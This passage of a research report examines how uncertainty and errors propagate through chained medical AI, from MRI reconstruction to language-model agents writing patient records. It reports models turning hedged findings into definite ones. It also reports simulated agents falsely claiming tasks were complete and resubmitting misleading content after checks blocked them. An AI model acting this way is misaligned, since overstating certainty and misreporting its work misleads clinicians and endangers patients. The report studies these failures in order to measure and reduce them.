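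The formula does not fully separate propagated from downstream uncertainty, because a worse image can also increase the downstream model's own uncertainty. When acceleration increased from twofold to eightfold, the propagated part rose from 22.0 to 24.6 ml and the downstream part rose from 59.9 to 65.6 ml. The formula attributes the rise in the downstream part to the downstream model, even though poorer images probably caused it.

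When the final result is a category, entropy takes the place of variance:

H = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

I = H − (1/T) Σ_t H_t

Here *p̄_c* is the probability of category *c*, averaged over all the sampled images, and *H_t* is the entropy of the prediction from image *t* alone. *H* is the joint uncertainty, and the mutual information, *I*, is the propagated part. Mehta and colleagues used the same subtraction with samples produced by varying the model. Because the samples here come from varying the image, *I* measures how much the prediction changes from one plausible image to another.

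Feiner and colleagues tested two classification tasks. One was to tell left knees from right knees, and the other was to identify a patient's sex from a brain scan:

| Downstream task | Acceleration | Joint uncertainty | Propagated part | Propagated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 2-fold | 64.2 ml | 22.0 ml | 12% of variance |
| Brain volume | 8-fold | 70.4 ml | 24.6 ml | 12% of variance |
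| Side of the knee | 4-fold | 0.0195 | 0.0032 | 16% of entropy |
| Side of the knee | 64-fold | 0.0693 | 0.0174 | 25% of entropy |
| Patient's sex | 2-fold | 0.116 | 0.052 | 45% of entropy |
| Patient's sex | 8-fold | 0.130 | 0.067 | 52% of entropy |

When the task was to tell left knees from right ones, the propagated uncertainty barely changed between 4-fold and 16-fold acceleration, even though the average uncertainty of the pixels rose by about 75%. This is probably because the task doesn't require fine detail. At 64-fold acceleration, the propagated uncertainty was more than five times as high as at 4-fold, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.7%.

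Propagated uncertainty made up a much larger share when the task was to identify the patient's sex, although a share of entropy is only roughly comparable to a share of variance. As with the segmentation errors discussed earlier, the effect of a poor upstream output depends on what the next step uses it for.

### From a spread of results to a calibrated interval

A spread of results is useful to a clinician only if it matches the actual errors. In the brain-volume experiment, the spread was too narrow. The joint standard deviation at twofold acceleration was 64.2 ml, but the root-mean-square error was 78.9 ml. If the errors are normally distributed, a range that should contain the true volume for 68% of patients would contain it for only about 58%.

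Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) added a correction for this in *CUTE-MRI*. Their system is meant to stop an MRI scan once it has collected enough data for a particular measurement. They tested it on the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap and on the heart's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

After each stage of the scan, a model generates 20 plausible reconstructions. A second network segments each one, and software computes the measurement from each segmentation. The average of these measurements is the estimate, *ŵ*, and their standard deviation is the uncorrected uncertainty, *σ*.

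The correction uses a method called conformal calibration, which needs a separate set of patients whose true measurements are known. For each of them, software divides the actual error by the predicted standard deviation:

score = |w − ŵ| / σ

If the estimate *ŵ* is 3.0 cm³, the true volume is 3.4 cm³ and the predicted standard deviation *σ* is 0.1 cm³, the score is 4, because the error is four times the predicted standard deviation. Software then sorts the scores of the *n* calibration patients from lowest to highest. For an accepted error rate *α*, *q* is the score at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number. The interval for a new patient is *ŵ* ± *qσ*.

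With 10 calibration patients and a target of 90%, *q* is the tenth score, which is the highest. If that score is 4, a new patient with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm³ gets an interval of ±0.4 cm³. In theory, at least 90% of such intervals contain the true value if new patients resemble the calibration patients. This guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage could be much lower for people with unusual anatomy if it is higher for everyone else.

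Fischer and colleagues simulated the shorter scans by hiding part of the data from complete ones. The correction made a large difference:

| At the point where the scan stopped | Knee, uncorrected | Knee, calibrated | Heart, uncorrected | Heart, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration | 32-fold | 4.35-fold | 13.2-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Average error | 0.91 cm³ | 0.42 cm³ | 16.5% | 5.9% |
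| Intervals containing the true value | 17.6% | 61.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Without calibration, the system stopped every knee scan at the first opportunity because the 20 results agreed closely with one another, even though they were wrong. The uncalibrated interval, one standard deviation either side of the estimate, should have contained the true value about 68% of the time if the errors were normally distributed, but it did so less than 20% of the time.

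One likely reason is that the 20 results differ only because of the reconstructions. The segmentation network gives one fixed answer for each image, so the method leaves out the uncertainty of the segmentation step. That uncertainty corresponds to the second term in the variance formula used by Feiner and colleagues, which was by far the larger term for brain volume. Calibration can widen the interval to compensate, but it cannot identify which patients have a doubtful segmentation.

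Even the calibrated intervals fell short of 90% coverage. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients differed. The stopping rule may also have contributed. They calibrated each acceleration level separately, but the system stops when an interval happens to be narrow, and such intervals may miss the true value more often than average. The heart study also used only five calibration patients, which can support a guarantee of at most 5/6, or about 83%. A 90% target would require the sixth-lowest of five scores, which does not exist.

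Wider intervals would contain the true value more often, but they can become too wide to help with a decision. If the system waited for narrow intervals before ending a scan, most scans would run to the end and the system would save little time. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the underlying models need to become more accurate. Computing time is less of an obstacle, because the whole calculation took under 4.5 seconds for a knee scan on a powerful graphics processor.

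### Simplifying assumptions

Feiner and colleagues treat each pixel's uncertainty as independent of its neighbours', so their sampled images differ by something like random grain. But errors in neighbouring pixels often occur together. For example, a whole boundary may be slightly too far to the left, or a small lesion may be missing entirely.

Whether pixel errors are independent can make a large difference to a measured volume. If 10,000 pixels each contribute an error of about one unit, the total is off by about 100 units when the errors are independent, because most of them cancel out, but by about 10,000 when they all have the same sign. The propagated uncertainty in the brain-volume experiment is therefore probably too low. The model that Fischer and colleagues used generates variation at several scales, from coarse to fine, so neighbouring pixels can change together.

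Feiner and colleagues' method also covers only aleatoric uncertainty. If a hospital's scanner differs from those in the training data, the reconstruction model may make larger errors without predicting a larger variance. Ensembles like those of Mehta and Shah capture some of this epistemic uncertainty, but five networks trained on the same patients can all make similar errors on unfamiliar data.

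Feiner and colleagues acknowledge that joint calibration remains unsolved. A downstream model that is well calibrated on clean images may be overconfident on reconstructed ones, so calibrating each step separately is not enough. Calibrating the final output avoids this problem but requires data from patients who have been through the whole chain and whose true results are known. A hospital that replaces one step would have to repeat this calibration.

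### Confident errors in reconstruction

Sampling reveals uncertainty only where the samples differ. If a reconstruction model leaves a lesion out of every image it generates, the images don't differ on whether the lesion is there, and the final interval can be as narrow as it would be for a healthy patient. This could happen with the accelerated scan described earlier, which looked good but had lost a lesion.

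Better networks cannot completely prevent such losses. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that details that leave no distinguishable trace in the raw measurements can disappear from the reconstruction. In one experiment, the researchers added blood vessels to a brain MRI image or removed some, then simulated an accelerated scan. The network produced nearly the same image as it had before the change.

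An ideal sampler would include the missing vessel in its images as often as such vessels occur in patients with the same measurements. The differences between the images would then show up as uncertainty. But a model trained on few examples of such vessels might never generate one.

Reconstruction models can also invent structures. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives two examples from earlier research: an extra groove on the surface of a brain, and a torn knee cartilage that appeared intact. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a CT image in which AI turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. The result looks like normal anatomy, and the mistake is clear only by comparison with the original scan.

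Earlier reconstruction networks had this problem too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions* reports a test of six such networks, led by Anders Hansen and Ben Adcock. Five of them blurred or removed details when the researchers made small structural changes to the images.

Common image-quality scores are poor at detecting such errors because they average over the whole image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that, under their assumptions, a reconstruction that erased a small stroke of 100 mm³ would change the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard score, by only about 0.03 decibels. This is equivalent to a change of about 0.7% in the average squared error.

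Mai and colleagues also reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction, and only 18 reported both an image-quality score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. The review is about how researchers test these methods, so it does not show how often reconstructions erase lesions in practice.

Kc and colleagues, who work at the FDA but do not speak for it, propose comparing each small patch of an AI image with the same patch of a fully sampled scan, instead of comparing whole images. Their method flags patches that differ too much at certain levels of detail. This can help developers test a product, but it cannot check an individual patient's accelerated scan because there is no fully sampled version for comparison.

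Uncertainty maps work without a reference scan. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses conformal calibration to give each pixel an uncertainty interval. At fourfold acceleration and above, the correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the true error was over 90%, compared with under 70% for a simpler method. This is a strong result, and some areas of high uncertainty coincided with disease. But the correlation is calculated across all pixels, so, as with other whole-image scores, a missed lesion covering a few pixels would hardly lower it. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends using such maps to help interpret images, while accepting that invented or missing details may never be entirely avoidable.

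### Uncertainty in products on the market

Some products on the market in 2026 report uncertainty, but generally about their own output. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software, Annalise Enterprise CXR, looks for up to 124 findings. According to the vendor's description in Hospital + Healthcare's *Harrison.ai Annalise Enterprise CXR AI chest X-ray* (2025), a confidence bar shows the likelihood of a finding and the model's uncertainty.

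Other products use a simple form of deferral, withholding a result when the uncertainty is too high. EchoGo Amyloidosis, which the FDA cleared in November 2024, analyses heart ultrasound for signs of a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. In a study of 1,164 patients, it gave "no classification" in 14.0% of cases because of uncertainty, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

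A product can also calculate certainty scores without showing all of them. AI-Rad, another chest X-ray product, assigns each finding a certainty score from 1 to 10 but displays only scores of 6 or more, according to AuntMinnie's *AI proves useful for confirming negative findings on chest x-rays*. A finding that scored 5 therefore looks the same on the screen as one that scored 1.

Scores from different products are also hard to combine. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) notes that one mammography product uses a scale from 1 to 10 and another uses percentages. Vendors rarely explain how often a given score is right, and a software update can change its meaning. Bernstein and colleagues propose that hospitals calculate error rates for each score from their own past cases. In their example, 98% of the mammograms that score 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 are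 false alarms. Developers who chain several products together would need similar information to combine the scores sensibly.

Hospitals cannot easily add the missing uncertainty estimates themselves. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes a way to produce uncertainty maps for software that outlines organs. The method needs the network's probabilities for each pixel, so hospitals cannot apply it directly to commercial systems. Monte Carlo propagation similarly needs the upstream product to supply either a distribution or a set of plausible outputs.

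None of the product descriptions above mentions uncertainty carried over from an earlier step, though they cover too few products to show what is typical of the market. If a reconstruction has erased a nodule, a detector may correctly report high confidence that the image contains no nodule, even though the patient has one.

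## Errors and lost uncertainty in chains of language models

Image-processing steps pass on images, outlines and measurements, but language models mostly pass on text. One model may describe a finding, another may summarise it with the patient's history, and a third may suggest what to do. The text often expresses uncertainty with only a word such as "possible", and a model can lose that uncertainty by leaving the word out.

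The best evidence on this comes from single rewriting steps, simulations and exam questions, not from diagnostic chains in hospitals.

### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 30% probability of pneumonia, and a language model reports this as "possible pneumonia". The next step receives only that phrase, which could mean 10% or 50%. If another model then shortens it to "pneumonia", the following step receives the same word as it would for a confirmed case, and may suggest antibiotics where a further test would have been better.

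When a model drops a word like "possible", the loss is hard to detect because the sentence still reads normally. A missing number is easier to catch because it often leaves an empty field that software can flag.

Hedges, or words that express uncertainty, are common in radiology. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) reports 155,542 of them in 276,778 chest X-ray reports, about one for every two reports. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of readers' written reasoning about chest X-rays, readers expressed uncertainty most often about pneumonia (78.1% of the time). Some hedges can disappear before the first handover. *UR²-MLLM* also compares radiologists' reports with those of a model trained to write them, and the model's range of hedges narrowed during training.

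Language models in a chain can write their results in labelled fields instead of free text. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a chain of four agents that sorts the findings in a report by body part and then checks the report for errors. Its language models write their results in a fixed format that software can read. But such a format preserves uncertainty only if one of its fields records it, and a model can still fill in that field wrongly.

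### How often rewriting removes a hedge

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested how well language models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite clinical text. They took 1,200 documents from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software then searched these for conditions that came with a phrase showing how certain the writer was. It found 9,184 such expressions, at five levels:

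| Level | Example | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of pneumonia" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely pneumonia" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "possible pneumonia" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out pneumonia" | 706 |

Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) did two tasks with each document. One was to summarise it for the next clinician, and the other was to rewrite it in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a plain prompt and with a cautionary one, which told it to add nothing and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across the three models:

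| Task and prompt | Conditions still mentioned | Original level kept, if mentioned | Made definite, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, cautionary | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, cautionary | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the plain prompts, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half of the time and made about two in five statements definite. They added uncertainty to only about 1–2% of statements. The cautionary prompt helped, especially with summaries, but the models still made about a quarter of the statements definite.

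The models also left out many conditions. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so not every omission is an error. But if a summary omits a possible tumour, a later step that receives only the summary cannot recover that information.

Language models can often recognise uncertainty when asked about it directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned 78.4% of 500 expressions to the right level, although it did worst on "possibly present". Du and colleagues suggest that models recognise hedges but drop them in favour of short, fluent text. A standard score for similarity of meaning was 82–86% in every test, so a developer who looked only at this score could miss the lost hedges.

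The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Two reviewers checked 891 expressions and found that the software had identified the condition and the phrase correctly in 82% of them. The levels are also not clearly separated. The paper's main text lists "suspicious for" as probable, but its appendix lists it as possible. About a third of the expressions are firm negatives, so the averages do not measure how often the models kept hedges.

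Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in whole reports. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they had five models rewrite the findings from 800 chest X-ray reports, and the certainty changed in only 2–5% of the sentences. One reason for the difference is that they counted every sentence, including those with no hedge to lose. They also used a language model to compare the certainty of the original and rewritten findings, while Du and colleagues used a list of phrases, which may miss an unusual hedge and count the statement as definite.

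The single-sentence test by Belem and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because half of its 800 radiology sentences contained a hedge. When the five models paraphrased these sentences, they changed the certainty of 24–38% of them. Four of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 did the opposite.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29% of the sentences, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, at 11%, compared with 19% for the full GPT-5.4. Belem and colleagues also told models to preserve certainty when paraphrasing scientific findings. This made increases and decreases about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the texts.

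### Several rewrites in a row

In a chain, models often rewrite text that has already been rewritten. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each of five models repeatedly paraphrase its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For four of the five models, the share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed under 15% throughout, so the decreases did not offset the increases.

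If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, five paraphrases would raise the certainty of 67% of the sentences (1 − 0.8^5). The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more vulnerable than others, or that later paraphrases sometimes undo earlier changes.

Hedges can disappear faster when each model selects what to pass on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article through chains of 100 language-model steps, instructing the model at each step to share the important parts. On average, 34% of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step, but the statements they qualified often remained.

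Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to very assertive. After 100 steps, all ten versions had nearly the same moderate level of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the most and least assertive shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. Language models can therefore remove uncertainty from a tentative text and add it to an assertive one. The same effect in a radiology chain would make a near-certain finding and a guess sound alike.

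These texts were not medical, and a diagnostic chain would probably have far fewer than 100 steps. But the early losses could matter even in a short chain, and readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals.

A check at the end of a chain may come too late to catch false claims. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of agents for financial analysis in which 60.7% of false claims remained at the end without any checks, and 58.4% remained after a final check. Earlier steps had already rewritten the claims and removed the details needed to verify them. A medical chain that extracts facts and then turns them into a narrative could have the same problem. Possible remedies are to check claims before each rewrite or to give the final checker the original text.

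### Measuring uncertainty inherited from earlier text

Running a language model several times to see how much its answers vary can give a misleading estimate of its uncertainty when the model is part of a chain. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that asks clarifying questions, selects a hypothesis and then has a language model write the diagnosis. For two patients' queries, the researchers kept the hypothesis fixed and repeated only the last step 500 times, and GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same diagnosis every time.

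This consistency does not show that the diagnosis was right, because a model given a wrong hypothesis might also repeat it 500 times. Varying only one step leaves out the uncertainty of the others, as with the knee scans described earlier. To measure propagated uncertainty, developers have to vary the upstream steps as well as the last one.

Some newer methods estimate this inherited uncertainty separately. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes one, UProp, which divides total uncertainty into a part from the current step and a part from earlier steps.

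*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) presents a method for passing uncertainty estimates along a chain of agents. In a test on 300 medical exam questions, the method improved the detection of faulty intermediate steps, which could let a system stop or seek more evidence before it reaches an answer. But another language model, GPT-5.5, labelled which steps were faulty, so the result depends on how accurate those labels were.

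### Errors when agents write to the record

An agent can also introduce errors when it gathers information and writes it into a patient's record. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, studied this in a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They used 48 synthetic scenarios with three kinds of task:

- recording a finding and whether anyone has told the responsible clinician about it
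- preparing the radiology section for a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists plan cancer treatment
- updating the status of a recommended follow-up

Every scenario had a version in which the documents agreed, and 43 also had a version with a misleading document, such as an outdated report or a letter that named the wrong side of the body. Six agents each worked through all 91 versions under each of three levels of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs.

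The main measure was the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, meaning a false or unsupported entry that could immediately affect the patient's care. With only basic system checks, such as access permissions, the results were:

| Agents and documents | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (lowest rate) | 7.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (highest rate) | 27.1% |
| All six agents, consistent documents | 14.9% |
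| All six agents, one misleading document | 25.0% |
| All six agents, all versions | 19.4% |

The rates for single agents are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs from 2.0% to 12.6%. This agent may also have had a small advantage because another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, although three radiologists then revised them.

The most common high-severity errors (30%) were statements that were more certain than their source or contradicted it. For example, an agent might record "pulmonary embolism excluded" because an older scan from another hospital showed no blood clot in the lungs, even though a clot could have formed since then. Another 26% were false claims that the task was complete.

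Across all safeguard levels, 45% of the 502 high-severity errors arose when the agent wrote its entry and 55% when it reported the task as complete. None arose while it was retrieving documents, partly because the evaluation counted only false statements and claims, and an agent makes neither when it opens a document. The underlying mistake may happen earlier, when the agent misjudges what it has read.

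The agents' use of the misleading documents supports this explanation. They opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that had one, whether or not a high-severity error followed. In these runs, the agents cited that document as the source for 58% of the high-severity errors in written entries. So in most cases, the agents seem to have found the document but not recognised that it was misleading.

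An error can become visible long after the step where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on general-purpose agents, reports that an invented fact caused a visible failure after a median of 5 steps, and a misread observation after a median of 8.5. These medians come from only 25 and 10 cases, respectively.

### Checks before each entry

Eminovic and colleagues tested two further layers of checks on the agents' documentation. Before an entry took effect, 11 fixed rules checked points such as whether the cited document was current and belonged to the right examination. A language-model checker could then compare the entry with all the available documents, including the certainty they expressed. An agent whose entry failed a check received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

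Averaged over the six agents, the share of runs with a high-severity error fell from 19.4% to 16.7% with the rules and to 13.2% with both layers. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance. The evidence for the total reduction of 6.2 percentage points is stronger (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5 points). Of runs with a misleading document, 17.4% still ended with a high-severity error.

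With both layers of checks, 404 of the 595 blocks (about two-thirds) stopped an action that would have been correct. These blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed successfully, because the agents could revise their entries. In a hospital, each unnecessary block would take up computing time or a person's attention.

A block also did not guarantee a good result. Of the 170 runs in which the checks rightly blocked something, 41 still contained a high-severity error. In some of these, the agent removed only the flagged claim and resubmitted the misleading content. In another run, the checks blocked a correct summary four times. The agent never saved it and asked for clarification instead, so the run counted as free of high-severity errors even though the summary was missing.

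The researchers replaced the checker, Gemma 4 31B, with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocked fewer actions (135 instead of 240) but did not reduce high-severity errors further. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors are based on documents that look reliable. A checker that tests whether a document supports an entry will approve a false statement if a plausible document contains it.

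The simulation used only German text, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult in places, so the error rates are not estimates of how often agents would make such mistakes in a hospital. The study also does not show whether similar checks would catch errors in interpreting images.

### Why agreement between models can be weak confirmation

Another possible safeguard is to ask several models and trust an answer they agree on. This works best if the models make different mistakes, but in the Charité simulation they often failed on the same scenarios. With only basic checks, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 scenarios, while all six made such errors in three others. If errors had been random, only about four or five scenarios would have been free of them, and all six agents would have been very unlikely to fail on the same scenario.

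Models can also choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, which could make agreement between models less informative as they improve. Shared errors may also be hard to detect from the models' confidence. In a small study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic both tended to be highly confident when they gave the same wrong answer.

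Shared evidence can make the models' answers even more similar. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models first answered without help. For the second test, a separate pipeline picked out the key terms in each question, searched the radiology reference site Radiopaedia and wrote a report of the evidence, and all 34 models received the same report.

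| | Without the report | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models that chose the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Questions on which at least 80% agreed but fewer than 40% were right | 1 | 3 |

The report helped the average model, but it did not make the most popular answer more reliable. That answer was right on 153 questions without the report and 149 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the average gain came from weaker models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, rose from 51% to 71%, while many stronger models changed little. The most popular answer was already right on most questions, so a weak model that switched to it raised the average without changing the vote.

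Agreement increased on the right answer for 95 questions (56%) and on a wrong answer for 11 (7%). So when the report increased agreement, the most popular answer was wrong about one time in ten. In the worst case, the share of models that answered correctly fell by 79 percentage points, or about 27 of the 34 models.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models rely on the same source. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose both models repeat the conclusion of a shared report that is right 90% of the time. They always agree, but their answer is still right only 90% of the time, no matter how many models repeat it.

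Real models fall between these extremes because they also use what they learned in training and can reject a bad report. Agreement was still informative in the Aachen study, where a median of 97% of the models chose the most popular answer when it was right, compared with 59% when it was wrong. With the shared report, right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

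The study used exam-style questions without images, so applying its findings to diagnostic chains is an inference. If three agents recommend the same treatment after reading the same upstream report, their agreement does not confirm the report. An agent that worked from the original images would provide more independent evidence, although it might still make some of the same mistakes as the other models.

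### When an extra step helps

Extra steps can also reduce errors. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding mistakes in written reports, such as a finding described as on the left in one sentence and on the right in another. In the one-step design, an advanced model looked for errors and verified them in a single prompt. The two-step design first used a cheap model to extract the findings and conclusions. The three-step design also moved verification into a separate prompt.

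The results for 1,000 reports were:

| Design | Reports flagged | Reports with a confirmed error | Positive predictive value | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 192 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Two steps | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Three steps | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The three-step design more than halved the number of reports people had to review and found at least as many errors. It also cost the least to run, because the cheaper model shortened the text that the advanced model had to process, and the verification step ran only when there was a possible error. Assuming a radiologist needs a minute to review each flagged report, Kim and colleagues estimate a total saving of about $497 per 1,000 reports compared with the one-step design.

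Unlike the second steps in the screening cascades discussed earlier, these extra steps did not filter out any of the errors that the simpler designs had found. But reviewers examined only the flagged reports, so the number of errors that all three designs missed is unknown. Even with three steps, about five in six flags were false alarms.

The benefit depended on the data and the model. In a set of 300 chest X-ray reports that were already clean, removing text in a separate first step lowered the positive predictive value from 8.3% to 4.7%, but these figures are imprecise because the set had only two confirmed errors. In the main test, using a smaller model for detection and verification lowered the three-step design's positive predictive value from 15.9% to 8.1%.

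The type of step matters more than the number of steps. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested medical questions in which patients describe their illness in their own words. Adding tools and agents to one pipeline lowered its average accuracy across 11 models from 53.1% to 50.8%. A simpler design, in which the model rewrote the patient's description in standard form before answering, reached 60.2%. But each question has one right answer, so accuracy does not measure whether the rewriting also removed some of the patient's uncertainty.

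## What a radiologist can and cannot check in a chained recommendation

A radiologist may have only minutes to decide whether to trust a suggestion for or against thrombectomy. Some of the results behind the suggestion are visible on the scan. Others come from calculations that nobody does by hand, and the last step may depend on a rule that the manufacturer has not published.

### How to check each output of the stroke chain

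| Output | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked vessel | Look at the artery on CT angiography | Little, if the artery is large and the images are good |
| ASPECTS | Score the plain CT again | Whether faint early changes are real |
| Core volume | Process the scan with other software | Which program is right if they disagree |
| Suggestion about thrombectomy | Apply the rule to the three results, if the rule is public | How the software weighed them, if it isn't |

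A radiologist can quickly confirm a flagged blockage because the flag shows where to look, but checking a scan with no flag takes longer because a missed blockage could be in any of the arteries.

Repeating the ASPECTS means judging ten regions, and the software's error rates suggest looking first and more carefully at the ones it left unmarked. In the test described earlier, e-ASPECTS marked 69% of damaged regions and wrongly marked 3% of undamaged ones. If those rates apply equally to every region, a patient with four damaged regions would get about three marks on average (4 × 0.69 + 6 × 0.03 ≈ 2.9). The software would then show a score of about 7 when the true score is 6.

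The core volume is harder to check. A radiologist can see whether the coloured area on the perfusion map is in a plausible place, but cannot tell by eye whether it measures 65 or 85 mL. A second program is only a partial check, because it uses the same images, so any patient movement affects both results.

If the last step uses a published rule, a radiologist can check it with arithmetic alone. But in Salehi and colleagues' scenario, the integration agent applies rules that it learned from data. The radiologist can still judge whether thrombectomy is appropriate, but cannot check whether the agent weighed the evidence sensibly.

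### When ASPECTS and core volume disagree

In that scenario, the software gives an ASPECTS of 7, which suggests limited damage, but the core volume suggests a different amount of damage. Salehi and colleagues don't report the volume. Suppose it is 85 mL, with 160 mL of under-supplied tissue, and the chain advises against thrombectomy.

Under the DEFUSE 3 rule described earlier, the under-supplied volume is large enough (1.9 times the core and 75 mL larger), but the estimated core is 15 mL over the 70 mL limit. How likely the true core is to be over the limit depends on the margin of error, which the software may not report. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 mL, there is a 23% chance that the true core is under 70 mL.

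The two results may not conflict. ASPECTS counts regions of very different sizes, so three small regions deep in the brain can add up to much less tissue than three regions at its surface. Plain CT also shows tissue changes that take time to develop, while perfusion CT shows blood flow at the time of the scan. Soon after a stroke, blood flow can be very low in tissue that still looks normal on plain CT. Later, if the clot has moved, perfusion CT can make the tissue look healthier than it is.

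In the time available, the radiologist could:

1. confirm on CT angiography that the artery is blocked, and on which side
2. rescore the plain CT, starting with the unmarked regions
3. check whether the core on the perfusion map lies in the area that the blocked artery supplies
4. look for movement, and check that the perfusion scan ran long enough to follow the dye through the brain
5. ask when the symptoms began

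These checks might resolve the conflict. If 20 mL of the supposed core is on the wrong side of the brain, that part is probably an artefact, and the remaining 65 mL is under the limit. If the plain CT shows two damaged regions that the software missed, the score drops to 5 and the large core becomes more plausible.

If both results look sound, the radiologist cannot determine in a few minutes whether the true core is above or below 70 mL. The radiologist can tell the team that the chain's advice depends on an uncertain volume, and the team can still decide using the other evidence. The 70 mL limit is one trial's selection rule, and later trials found that thrombectomy can also help many patients with larger cores.

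The radiologist would still not know whether the integration agent took the disagreement into account. In the scenario, the quality agent also accepted images with moderate motion blur, and nothing shows whether the later agents received a warning about the blur.

### What compound opacity means

Salehi and colleagues describe several sources of compound opacity. To understand a recommendation, someone would have to know how each agent reached its result, what it passed on and how the system combined the results. Agents may also respond to one another over several rounds, so the order of events can matter.

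Their lung cancer scenario shows what this could mean in practice. One agent finds a 3.2 cm tumour, three suspicious lymph nodes and a possible nodule on the lining of the lung. Another finds a suspicious spot in a vertebra. A staging agent puts the cancer at stage IVA, and a treatment agent then recommends drugs instead of surgery. A doctor who asks why would face several gaps:

- **Unknown thresholds.** It is unclear how suspicious the nodule had to look before the first agent reported it.
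- **Undocumented resolution of conflicts.** The two scans disagree about one lymph node, and there is no record of how the staging agent dealt with this.
- **Lost confidence.** The first agent may have been unsure about the nodule without telling the others.
- **Explanations of single components.** A heat map can show which part of an image influenced one agent, but not why the system recommended drugs.

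Heat maps can be unreliable even for a single component. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which some heat map methods scored 0.024 to 0.16 for locating disease, where 1 is perfect.

But not every gap affects the result. The rules for staging lung cancer are public, so a doctor can check the stage from the findings. A single metastasis in a vertebra is enough for stage IVA, whatever the nodule turns out to be. If the spot in the vertebra is harmless, the stage depends on the nodule. The cancer is stage IVA if the nodule is malignant and stage III if it is benign, and surgery is an option for some patients with stage III cancer. For this patient, finding out what the spot in the vertebra is, which may need another scan or a biopsy, is therefore the most useful check and matters more than reconstructing how five agents interacted.

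### The claim about 80% interpretability

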